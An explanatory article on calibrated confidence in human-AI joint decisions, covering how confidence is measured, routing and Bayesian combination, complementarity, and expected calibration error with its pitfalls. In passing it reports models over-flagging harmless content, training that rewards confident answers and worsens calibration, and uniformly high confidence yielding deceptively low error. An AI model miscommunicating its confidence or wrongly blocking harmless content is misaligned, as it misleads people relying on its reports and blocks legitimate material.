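# Calibrated confidence and joint decisions by humans and AI

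## Confidence and joint decisions

In the study of judgment, confidence is the probability that a person or an AI model assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to its own answer being correct. A doctor who is 90% sure of a diagnosis has a confidence of 0.9 in it. When two parties answer the same question but can use only one answer, knowing each other's confidence helps each judge how far to trust the other. Psychologists have long studied such joint decisions in pairs of people. More recent work pairs a person with a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to generate text.

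A human fact-checker and an AI model might work through the same list of claims, such as "The Eiffel Tower is taller than the Chrysler Building". Each judges every claim true or false and states how sure they are, and their editor needs one verdict per claim. In a very similar study by Google DeepMind researchers, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), 475 paid online workers and an AI model with a search engine judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models.

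Confidence is the probability a person or AI assigns to their answer being correct, which can differ from the probability they assign to the claim being true. A fact-checker who gives a claim a 30% chance of being true will answer "false" with 70% confidence. Confidence on a true-or-false question therefore ranges from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

It is less settled whether the feeling of sureness that people report is a probability of this kind. The leading theory in psychology, the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, holds that it is. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* notes that behavioural tests have both supported and contradicted the theory, and its own results contradict it. Treating people's reports as probabilities is still worthwhile, because only then can they be compared with how often the person is right.

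### The forms confidence takes

The simplest way to express confidence is as a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers show a model the question and its own answer, ask how confident it is from 0 to 100 that the answer is correct, and divide by 100. Researchers often give people a coarser scale. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) offered raters five steps from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". To convert a step on such a scale into a probability, someone has to check how often answers at that step were right.

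Models' confidence values are also coarse, even when they can choose from a hundred. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. This limits the choice of cut-offs for anyone who wants to take the doubtful cases away from the model. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next possible cut-off set aside 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate.

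In ordinary speech, people prefer to express confidence in words rather than numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 expressions of uncertainty from earlier psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings each, and calculated the mean probability people assign to them: 0 for "impossible", 0.50 for "tossup" and 0.99 for "definite". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to rate eleven expressions and compared the ratings with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but they rated "possible" at about 51 out of 100 on average, while people rated it at about 37. Averages like these can also hide disagreement, since some people read "possible" as near zero and others as near fifty. If a model describes a claim as "possibly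 true", a fact-checker may therefore infer a different probability from the one the model would assign to the phrase.

Confidence can also be measured from a model's internal computations instead of from what it states. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it answers a claim with the single word "true", the probability of that word can serve as its confidence. For longer answers, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes asking the model a separate question about whether its answer is true. The confidence is then the probability it assigns to "true" as against "false". Other researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.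 Which of these methods can be used depends on access to the model. Merdjanovska and colleagues point out that several commercial services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's Claude, do not return token probabilities. Probes require access to the model's internal activity.

Anyone can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. Models generate words partly at random, so their answers vary from run to run, and how often the answers agree is a measure of confidence. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted replies, took the most common verdict and used the share of replies that agreed with it. Forty "true" verdicts out of 50 give a confidence of 80%. When answers are free text, somebody has to sort them by meaning before counting, as Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did with 20 answers per question in *Toward Human-AI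 Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The drawback is that 50 answers take about 50 times as much computing as one. A stated number, a token probability or a probe takes roughly the computing of a single run, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). Steyvers and Peters point to a similar theory in psychology, that people feel sure to the extent that the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

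These measures can differ. A model's stated confidence in a verdict may be 95% even though it reaches that verdict in only 40 of 50 runs. Reporting "the AI's confidence" therefore involves choosing one of these measures.

### Three ways to decide jointly

Nearly all human-AI teams follow one of three workflows, according to Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Assistance is by far the most common: the fact-checker sees the AI's verdict and its confidence, and then decides. In one version of their experiment, Jain and colleagues displayed the confidence as a label with a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)", and told raters to treat it as the likelihood that the AI's verdict was correct. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), such a display is meant to help people judge case by case whether to accept the AI's answer. Researchers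 call it appropriate reliance when a person accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. The fact-checker decides how much weight to give the AI's confidence, without a fixed rule.

In routing, a fixed rule rather than a person chooses between the human's answer and the AI's for each claim. Jain and colleagues used the simplest kind of rule, which accepts the AI's verdict if its confidence is above a set threshold and the human's verdict otherwise. Content moderation often works this way, with a model removing the obvious cases and people handling the ambiguous ones. This rule doesn't use the human's confidence. Xu and colleagues also tried rules that do, such as taking whichever answer has the higher confidence, or taking the human's only when the human is sure and the AI is not.

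There is a best possible rule of this type, at least when every mistake costs the same. Nalisnick and colleagues write it as a comparison of two probabilities for a given case x. The case should go to the human when

P(human is right | x) > P(AI's best answer is right | x)

and to the AI otherwise. In practice nobody knows either probability, and confidence has to stand in for them.

The remaining method is to combine both answers by a formula. Nalisnick and colleagues set out one from earlier work by Kerrigan and colleagues, which applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the AI gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, and the fact-checker answers "false". Suppose also that, on past claims, the fact-checker called 80% of the false ones false, and 20% of the true ones. The formula multiplies the AI's probability for each possibility by the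 chance that the fact-checker would answer "false" if that possibility held:

- claim true: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- claim false: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

"False" has 0.24 of the total 0.38, so the joint verdict is "false", with a confidence of about 63%. If the AI had started from 90%, the products would have been 0.18 for "true" and 0.08 for "false", and the joint verdict would have been "true", at about 69%. A change in the AI's confidence can therefore change the joint verdict even when the human's and the AI's own verdicts stay the same.

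Here the human fact-checker contributes only a verdict and a track record. A stated confidence of 80% could replace the track record, and would give the same result if true and false claims are equally common. Both calculations depend on the fact-checker's verdict being independent of the AI's, given whether the claim is true. That independence fails if the two tend to be wrong about the same claims.

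### Complementarity

Editors have little reason to use two checkers if one does as well alone. The hoped-for gain from combining a human and an AI is usually called complementarity, which Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, define as a level of performance that neither the human nor the AI can attain individually. They add that studies have rarely observed it.

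A human and an AI meet the standard for joint decisions only if they do better together than either does alone. Suppose a fact-checker alone gets 72 claims in 100 right, the AI alone gets 78, and the two together get 75. The AI has helped the fact-checker, but an editor would have done better to use the AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls doing better than the human alone "augmentation" and doing better than either alone "synergy". It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone.

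Whether complementarity is possible depends on how much the fact-checker's errors overlap with the AI's. The table below sorts 100 claims by who was right. In both columns, the fact-checker gets 72 right and the AI gets 78. The numbers are invented, though the 12 in the first column is close to the 12.7% that Shi and colleagues measured in one comparison.

| Out of 100 claims | Errors mostly differ | Errors overlap |
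|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 72 |
| Only the human right | 12 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 22 |
| Right if someone always picks the better answer | 90 | 78 |

When the errors overlap, the fact-checker is right only on claims the AI also gets right, so even a perfect chooser scores 78, the same as the AI alone. When the errors mostly differ, a perfect chooser reaches 90. Shi and colleagues call the share of cases that only the human gets right the opportunity, and the share that only the AI gets right the risk. Choosing can raise the better member's score by at most the smaller of these two shares, which is 12 claims when the errors mostly differ. The two members' accuracy figures are the same in both columns, so this limit cannot be worked out from them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically,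 and reports that current models do not naturally meet its conditions on a range of forecasting tests.

People and AI can make different errors because they have different information or different abilities. In one experiment in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, people had a photograph of the property as well as the AI's suggestion. In another, the researchers varied how much the AI's abilities differed from people's. A fact-checker can call a witness, while a model has been trained on far more text than any person could read. But if both rely on the same encyclopedia article, they will probably repeat the same mistake.

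The ceiling of 90 applies to choosing between two finished answers. Assistance can in principle exceed it, because a fact-checker who sees the AI's evidence may work out something that both had missed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the related point that when a question has more than two possible answers, a team may settle on one that neither member first proposed.

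Joint decisions don't become more accurate just because the two checkers make different errors. In the first column the checkers disagree on 30 claims, and because each claim is either true or false, exactly one of them is right each time. An editor who tosses a coin over those 30 can expect to get 15 right, for a total of 75, which is worse than printing the AI's verdicts. To beat the AI, the editor must pick correctly on more than 18 of the 30. A rule that switched to the human on 10 of the 12 claims that only the human had right, and by mistake on 4 of the 18 that only the AI had right, would bring the total to 84. The editor therefore needs a way to tell, claim by claim, whose answer to take, and confidence is the obvious candidate.

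### The claim about calibration

Researchers commonly hold that people can rely on an AI appropriately only if its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, states, "Appropriate reliance requires well-calibrated AI confidence". *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) describes the demand for well-calibrated confidence values as the "conventional wisdom", and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as "commonly believed". Extended to human teammates, the claim is that any teammate's confidence can usefully inform a joint decision only if it is calibrated.

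## What it means to be well calibrated

A person or an AI model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence it uses. As a formula:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p in use

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the share of correct answers among those with confidence p. For a fact-checker who only ever states 60%, 80% or 100%, the formula must hold at each of those three levels. Researchers check this by grouping answers of similar confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

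### Origins in weather forecasting

The idea comes from meteorology. Historians long credited W. E. Cooke with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, in 1906, though *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) traces part of the reasoning further back. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a 1920 table in which a forecaster named Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were slightly too low. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide, which, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, left the field with unusually large sets of forecasts to evaluate. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", and *Reliability of Subjective Probability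 Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from such programmes that forecasters could state probabilities reliably.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid (1982) defined calibration in the form still in use. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Dawid's forecaster gives probabilities for events such as rain, but the definition also applies to a fact-checker's confidence in their own answer if the event is "this answer is correct". Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in a paper on how to measure calibration, treat correctness as the event in this way to express several versions of the definition in one formula.

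Dawid's definition compares forecasts with what happened, so it doesn't require anyone to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, or even to believe that there is one. This is convenient for fact-checking, because a claim about the height of the Eiffel Tower is already true or false, and 80% confidence in it reflects only what the fact-checker knows.

Dawid proved a result about forecasters who are consistent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learn each day's outcome before forecasting the next. For any set of days picked using only information available before each day's weather, such forecasters must be certain that the share of rainy days will approach their average forecast as the set grows, though they may be wrong. Dawid found the result troubling, since real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated and no realistic one would be sure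 of it. In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that consistency is a very mild demand, because even a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is perfectly consistent.

The theorem also depends on feedback, which a fact-checker working through a list may not get. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the case without feedback, in which a consistent judge facing a set of events that look interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if the judge considers the events independent. If forty claims all rest on one encyclopedia that may be unreliable, the fact-checker could be wrong about most of them at once, and so should not expect to be calibrated on that list even if their reasoning is flawless.

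### Many answers and the set they belong to

A single answer is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. The UK Met Office used to explain on its website that if no rain follows an 80% forecast, the forecast "wasn't wrong, because it didn't say rain was certain". Similarly, a fact-checker who is 99% sure of a verdict and turns out to be wrong may still be well calibrated, because a calibrated person makes an average of one mistake in every hundred answers at that level. Three mistakes in the first ten answers would be evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated person would have roughly one chance in 9,000 of making at least that many. One wrong answer is enough to show miscalibration only at 100% confidence, where every answer has to be correct.

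In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) calls a finite list of predictions calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose a fact-checker gives five verdicts with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. These add up to 4, so the fact-checker is calibrated on the list if exactly four verdicts are correct. Calibrated probabilities give the number of events that will occur, in Höltgen's words, "without telling you which ones".

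This version is looser than the formula at the start of the section, because errors at different levels can cancel out. Someone might give half their answers at 90% confidence and get 80% of those right, then give the other half at 60% confidence and get 70% of those right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 75%, even though they are too sure at the 90% level and not sure enough at the 60% level. Researchers call it overconfidence when confidence is higher than accuracy, and underconfidence when it is lower.

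Errors can cancel out in the stricter version too, across subjects instead of levels. Suppose a fact-checker gives 200 verdicts with 80% confidence, half on sport and half on medicine:

| Subject | Verdicts at 80% confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 100 | 92 |
| Medicine | 100 | 68 |
| Both | 200 | 160 |

Over the whole list, the fact-checker is perfectly calibrated at 80%. But for an editor who handles only medical claims, the fact-checker is overconfident. If three quarters of next month's claims are medical, accuracy at 80% confidence will fall to 74%, even though the fact-checker hasn't changed. Difficulty can have the same effect. A person who is 90% sure may be right nine times in ten on easy claims but much less often on hard ones. Describing someone as well calibrated is therefore incomplete without specifying the set of questions.

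Calibration can't be required on every set of claims. Nobody is calibrated on the set of claims they got wrong, and if each claim formed its own set, only complete certainty in a correct answer would count as calibrated. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, limits the requirement to sets that someone could pick out in advance from the information the forecaster had, such as the Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. By this standard, the medical claims are a fair test because the fact-checker can see that a claim is medical before answering.

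### Constant forecasts, disagreement and one-off questions

Someone who answers every question with 69% confidence and is right 69% of the time is well calibrated, because the formula holds for the only value of p they use. Dawid noted the same of a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. For this reason he didn't regard calibration as enough to make forecasts good, and wrote only that people had often taken it as "a minimal desirable property". The constant 69% doesn't help an editor choose which verdicts to accept, since it is the same for all of them.

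Two well-calibrated forecasters can also disagree about every event. In an example from *Calibeating* (2022), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while the other says 50% every day, and both are calibrated. So if a fact-checker is 60% sure that a claim is true and the AI is 90% sure, the editor can't conclude from their disagreement that either is miscalibrated.

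Disagreement between calibrated forecasters usually comes from a difference in information. Dawid describes two forecasters who use the same information and are calibrated on every set of days which that information can pick out. Their forecasts must converge in the long run. If one of them has extra information, such as past temperatures and wind speeds, they can keep disagreeing, but on the days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, the other's forecasts will vary around an average of 40%. In practice, people can check calibration on only a limited number of sets, so forecasters can disagree even when they share the same data. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that several models can fit the data equally well on a large collection of sets and still differ widely on individual cases.

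Calibration applies even to questions that will never come up again, such as whether a minister said a particular sentence at a particular meeting, because answers are grouped by confidence, whatever their subject. Dawid mentions studies that mixed questions about the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR.

Calibration can't be used to check the probability given for a single case. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen presumes this figure is the frequency among women with the same gene mutation. But Jolie also belonged to many other groups, and doctors who grouped patients differently could have reached a different figure and been equally well calibrated. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Dawid concluded that calibration cannot determine a definitive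 risk for any individual.

### The chosen answer and the alternatives

So far, this section has discussed calibration only for the answer that a person or model chose, which Silva Filho and colleagues call confidence calibration. A model can also give a probability to every possible answer, and they use the term multiclass calibration when all of those probabilities are calibrated. They warn that researchers often overlook how much weaker confidence calibration is.

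An AI that sorts claims into true, misleading and false might give each of 100 claims probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If 70 of the claims are true, 5 misleading and 25 false, its confidence in "true" is calibrated, but its other two probabilities are far off. An editor who has ruled out "true" for one of these claims and goes by the AI's second choice, "misleading", will usually be wrong. Calibrated confidence in the top verdict is also not enough for combining answers by Bayes' rule, which uses the probability of every possible verdict.

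The two properties can differ even when there are only two possible answers, although Silva Filho and colleagues treat them as equivalent in that case. Pooling "true" and "false" verdicts can hide opposite errors. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts of "true" and 100 of "false", all with 80% confidence, and gets 90 of the first and 70 of the second right. Its confidence is calibrated, because 160 of the 200 verdicts are right, but it is too low for the "true" verdicts and too high for the "false" ones. As a result, claims to which the AI gives an 80% chance of being true are true 90% of the time, and claims to which it gives a 20% chance are true 30% of the time.

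### Accuracy, trust and honesty

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A fact-checker who is right on 60% of claims and always 60% sure is calibrated, while one who is right on 90% and always 99% sure is overconfident. Learning more can make calibration worse for a time if accuracy rises but confidence stays the same.

In research on people and AI, the word "calibrate" has a second use. Steyvers and Peters want people to be able to "appropriately calibrate their reliance" on a model's recommendations. This is often called trust calibration, and it is a property of the user, whose reliance on the AI should match how dependable the AI is. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. An editor may ignore a perfectly calibrated AI, and an editor who has learned from experience that an AI's "95% sure" means right about 70% of the time can trust that miscalibrated AI to exactly the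 right degree.

Calibration also does not show that a forecaster is sincere. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with observing that well-calibrated forecasts need not be the forecaster's honest opinions. A fact-checker who knows the truth about 100 claims could deliberately give the wrong verdict on 20 of them and attach 80% confidence to all 100. Those confidences would be perfectly calibrated, even though none would reflect what the fact-checker believes. A forecaster can even be calibrated without having an opinion about the subject. *Calibeating* recounts a theorem, published by Foster and Vohra in 1998, that a forecaster can follow a procedure guaranteed to give calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. Sincere people can also be badly miscalibrated, for example if they feel 95% sure but are right 70% of the time.

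### Confidence in people and in models

The formula needs only a list of answers, the confidence in each and whether each was correct, so it applies to people and models alike. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), AI researchers took the concept of calibration from psychology and neuroscience. Calibration puts both teammates' confidence on a common scale. Silva Filho and colleagues compare calibrated probabilities to temperature readings, which anyone can combine or check against a fixed threshold for fever. If 80% means "right 80 times in 100" for both the fact-checker and the AI, the editor can compare their numbers directly.

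Confidence numbers measure different things in people and AI. A person reports how sure they feel, and psychologists typically attribute that feeling to a second assessment of the thinking that led to the answer. Steyvers and Peters note that a language model may not make this second assessment unless someone prompts it to. They add that people who look overconfident or underconfident may be responding sensibly to rewards. For example, a fact-checker whose employer punishes confident mistakes has a reason to say 80% when they feel 95% sure.

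A model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the agreement between its repeated runs can each be well or poorly calibrated independently of the others. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models appear to have internal signals of uncertainty but often don't convey them reliably in what they write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that further training on human feedback made the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 less well calibrated, possibly because the systems that scored its answers during this training tend to rate confident ones higher.

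## Checking calibration by binning confidence against accuracy

Calibration is defined by the accuracy at each level of confidence, but a fact-checker may state 83% only twice in a year, which is far too few answers to estimate accuracy. The usual remedy is to group answers of similar confidence into bins and treat each bin as one level. Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues (2022) note in *Calibrate* that Hallenbeck's 1920 table of rain forecasts had ten bins, and that many researchers still use ten or fewer.

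The check has five steps:

1. Collect past answers, each with the confidence that the person or model gave at the time, and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on up to 100%.
3. Work out the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin.
4. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. This plot is a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.
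5. Average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE.

As a formula:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the vertical bars make every gap positive. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", because the ECE is only an estimate of the true calibration error, the average gap that would remain with unlimited answers and no bins.

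Each point on the plot belongs at its bin's mean confidence, not at the middle of the bin's range. Kängsepp and colleagues give the example of a bin from 0 to 10% with an accuracy of 8%. If the mean confidence is 2%, there is a gap of 6 points, and if it is 8% there is none, yet a bar drawn across the whole bin looks the same in both cases. It also matters how answers given with complete certainty are binned. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) separates answers with exactly 100% confidence from those at 90 to 99%.

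### Two hundred answers

Suppose a fact-checker has judged 200 claims true or false, with these (invented) results:

| Confidence range | Mean confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 33–77% | 0 |
| 60–70% | 65% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–78% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 50–80% | 10 |
| 80–90% | 85% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 57–83% | 15 |
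| 90–100% | 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 70–90% | 15 |
| All | 80% | 200 | 138 | 69% | 63–75% | 11 |

The ECE is (20 × 0 + 30 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.15 + 60 × 0.15) / 200 = 22 / 200 = 0.11. On average, the fact-checker's confidence is 11 percentage points away from their accuracy.

In this table the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy (80% − 69%) only because no bin is underconfident. If some bins had been underconfident by the same amounts, the ECE would have been the same but the overall difference would have been smaller. The ECE therefore can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Michael and colleagues also report the overall difference.

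The intervals come from the standard formula for a proportion, accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n). In the top bin, the interval is 80% plus or minus about 10 points, so the mean confidence of 95% is well outside it. A calibrated person would get about 57 of those 60 answers right and would have less than one chance in 10,000 of getting 48 or fewer, so the fact-checker is clearly overconfident in this bin.

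The interval for the 60–70% bin runs from 42% to 78%, so the fact-checker could be overconfident, underconfident or calibrated at that level. Establishing a 5-point gap would take about 370 answers in that bin instead of 30. Even the 10-point gap in the 70–80% bin could be due to chance.

The ECE also needs a benchmark, because chance alone makes it greater than zero. A perfectly calibrated fact-checker who gave the same 200 confidences would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. An observed value of 0.11 is well above that, but an editor who saw 0.05 would have no reason to suspect miscalibration.

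### Errors that bins hide and errors they invent

Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives half of the answers in its 80–90% bin a confidence of 82% and gets 92% of them right, and gives the other half 88% and gets 78% right. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the gap is zero, although every confidence is off by 10 points. Kängsepp and colleagues proved that calculating the ECE is equivalent to fitting a line to the answers in each bin, assuming that accuracy rises by one point for every point of confidence. The ECE misses the errors in this example because it treats every confidence in a bin as off by the same amount in the same direction.

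Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer answers in each. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 20 answers at 75% should get 15 right, but will often get 13 or 17. The expected gap between confidence and accuracy is about 8 percentage points, entirely due to chance. With 80 answers it is about 4 points, because halving the gap takes four times as many answers. Averaging over more bins doesn't help, because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

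Michael and colleagues avoided this problem for one kind of question. They gave language models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. US life tables, which have no equivalent in fact-checking, give the actual probability for each guess, so the researchers could compare the models' confidence with that probability instead of with a single right or wrong outcome.

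Pooling subjects can hide errors even when every bin is full, as with the sport and medical claims in the previous section. Pooling questions with different numbers of options can do the same. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model whose points lay close to the diagonal over 1,065 questions, with an ECE of 0.073. But the model was underconfident by 5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions with three to five options, and overconfident by 22 on those with eleven or more. The first group dominated the total because it contained 681 of the questions. Similarly, medical questions make up about two thirds of the benchmark in *Chinese Decision* (2026), so an ECE for the whole benchmark mostly reflects the model's calibration on medicine.

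Splitting the answers by subject makes each bin smaller, which inflates the ECE. For this reason, *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI content moderators, uses the pooled ECE as its main measure. It also reports separate ECEs for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on the harmful items and 0.73 on the harmless ones, many of which it wrongly flagged. The split shows where the model's mistakes are, but it isn't a fair test of calibration by Dawid's standard, because nobody can pick out the harmful items in advance. If a perfectly calibrated moderator flags 100 posts with 80% confidence, it will be right about the 80 harmful ones and wrong about the 20 harmless ones.

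### Choosing the bins

Bins can each cover the same range of confidence (equal width) or hold the same number of answers (equal count). Five equal-count bins for the 200 claims would have 40 answers each, instead of between 20 and 60. The choice can change the conclusion. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated between 50% and 90% confidence with equal-width bins.

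When Roelofs and colleagues tested the ECE, its most popular version used 15 bins of equal width. To measure its error, they needed cases where they knew the true calibration error. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, drew artificial samples from those curves, and compared each sample's ECE with the true value.

The ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the number of bins and the sample size. The best number of bins grew with the sample size. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, since any departure from the diagonal counts as error. Equal-count bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins, because the classifiers were usually very confident, which left the lower equal-width bins almost empty.

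These errors affected the researchers' choice between methods of recalibration, which replace a model's stated confidence with the accuracy that past data show for it. Using the standard ECE, they chose the best method for only three of the ten classifiers, compared with seven using their own version. Their version uses equal-count bins and keeps adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this version for language models.

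Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived an upper limit on the ECE's total bias, assuming that accuracy changes gradually with confidence. This limit is lowest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers. With eight times as many answers, the best number of bins therefore only doubles, and the limit on the bias halves. The researchers show that this slow improvement is a basic limitation of binning.

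*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Sturges' rule, a traditional formula for histograms, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. For the fact-checker's 200 answers, it would give nine bins with about 22 answers in each. Luck alone would produce gaps of around 8 points in many of those bins, so five bins would be safer. Kängsepp and colleagues suggest fitting the diagram to part of the answers with various numbers of bins and keeping the number that best predicts the rest.

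Language models pose a different problem for binning because they use a few confidence values most of the time. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. Most equal-width bins are then nearly empty. Equal-count bins don't work well either, because there is no sensible way to divide identical values among several bins, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 in 68% of its answers. For such a model it is simplest to give each common value its own bin, which also prevents errors at different values from cancelling out.

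### Measures that don't reward misreporting

A low ECE isn't always a good sign. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that gives uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can usually lower their ECE by hiding what they know.

The perfectly calibrated fact-checker whose 200 confidences match those in the table has an expected ECE of about 0.05. If they said 80% every time, their average confidence would be the same, but all 200 answers would fall into one bin and the expected ECE would drop to about 0.02. They would look better calibrated, even though a constant confidence is useless to the editor.

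Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that every calibration measure known at the time had this flaw. Replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increased the measured error, whatever the outcomes. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected value by reporting the true probabilities, and they constructed the first perfectly truthful one for forecasts that researchers evaluate all at once. The averaged two-bin calibration error works as follows:

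1. Pick a cut-off q at random between 0 and 1, and divide the answers into those with confidence below q and the rest.
2. In each group, add up confidence minus outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Square the two totals, add them together and divide by N².
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

In the fact-checker's table, confidence minus outcome adds up to 0, 1.5, 4, 7.5 and 9 in the five bins. A cut-off of 80% gives totals of 5.5 below and 16.5 above, and their squares add up to 302.5. If every answer has its bin's mean confidence, this sum of squares averages about 436 over all cut-offs, and dividing by 200² gives 0.011. A calibrated fact-checker with the same confidences would average 0.0007, about a fifteenth as much.

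The measure is truthful because of how it treats luck. When outcomes are independent, the variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances. Luck therefore adds the same expected amount to the measure however the answers fall into groups:

expected error = error from misreporting + Σ p(1 − p) / N²

where p is the true probability that each answer is right. A forecaster can't change the last term by changing their reports, and honest reports make the first term zero. The ordinary ECE averages the gap within each bin, so luck counts for less when the bins are few and large, and saying 80% every time exploits this. With the two-bin measure, that trick can at best tie with honesty on a fixed list of claims, and it does worse on average over lists drawn at random.

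The argument assumes that outcomes are independent, so it doesn't apply to claims that all rely on the same encyclopedia. The result is also harder to interpret than an average gap of 11 points. And because the term for luck is smaller when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, two perfectly calibrated fact-checkers can get different values if one knows more. So the measure partly reflects how informative the confidence is, as does the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome).

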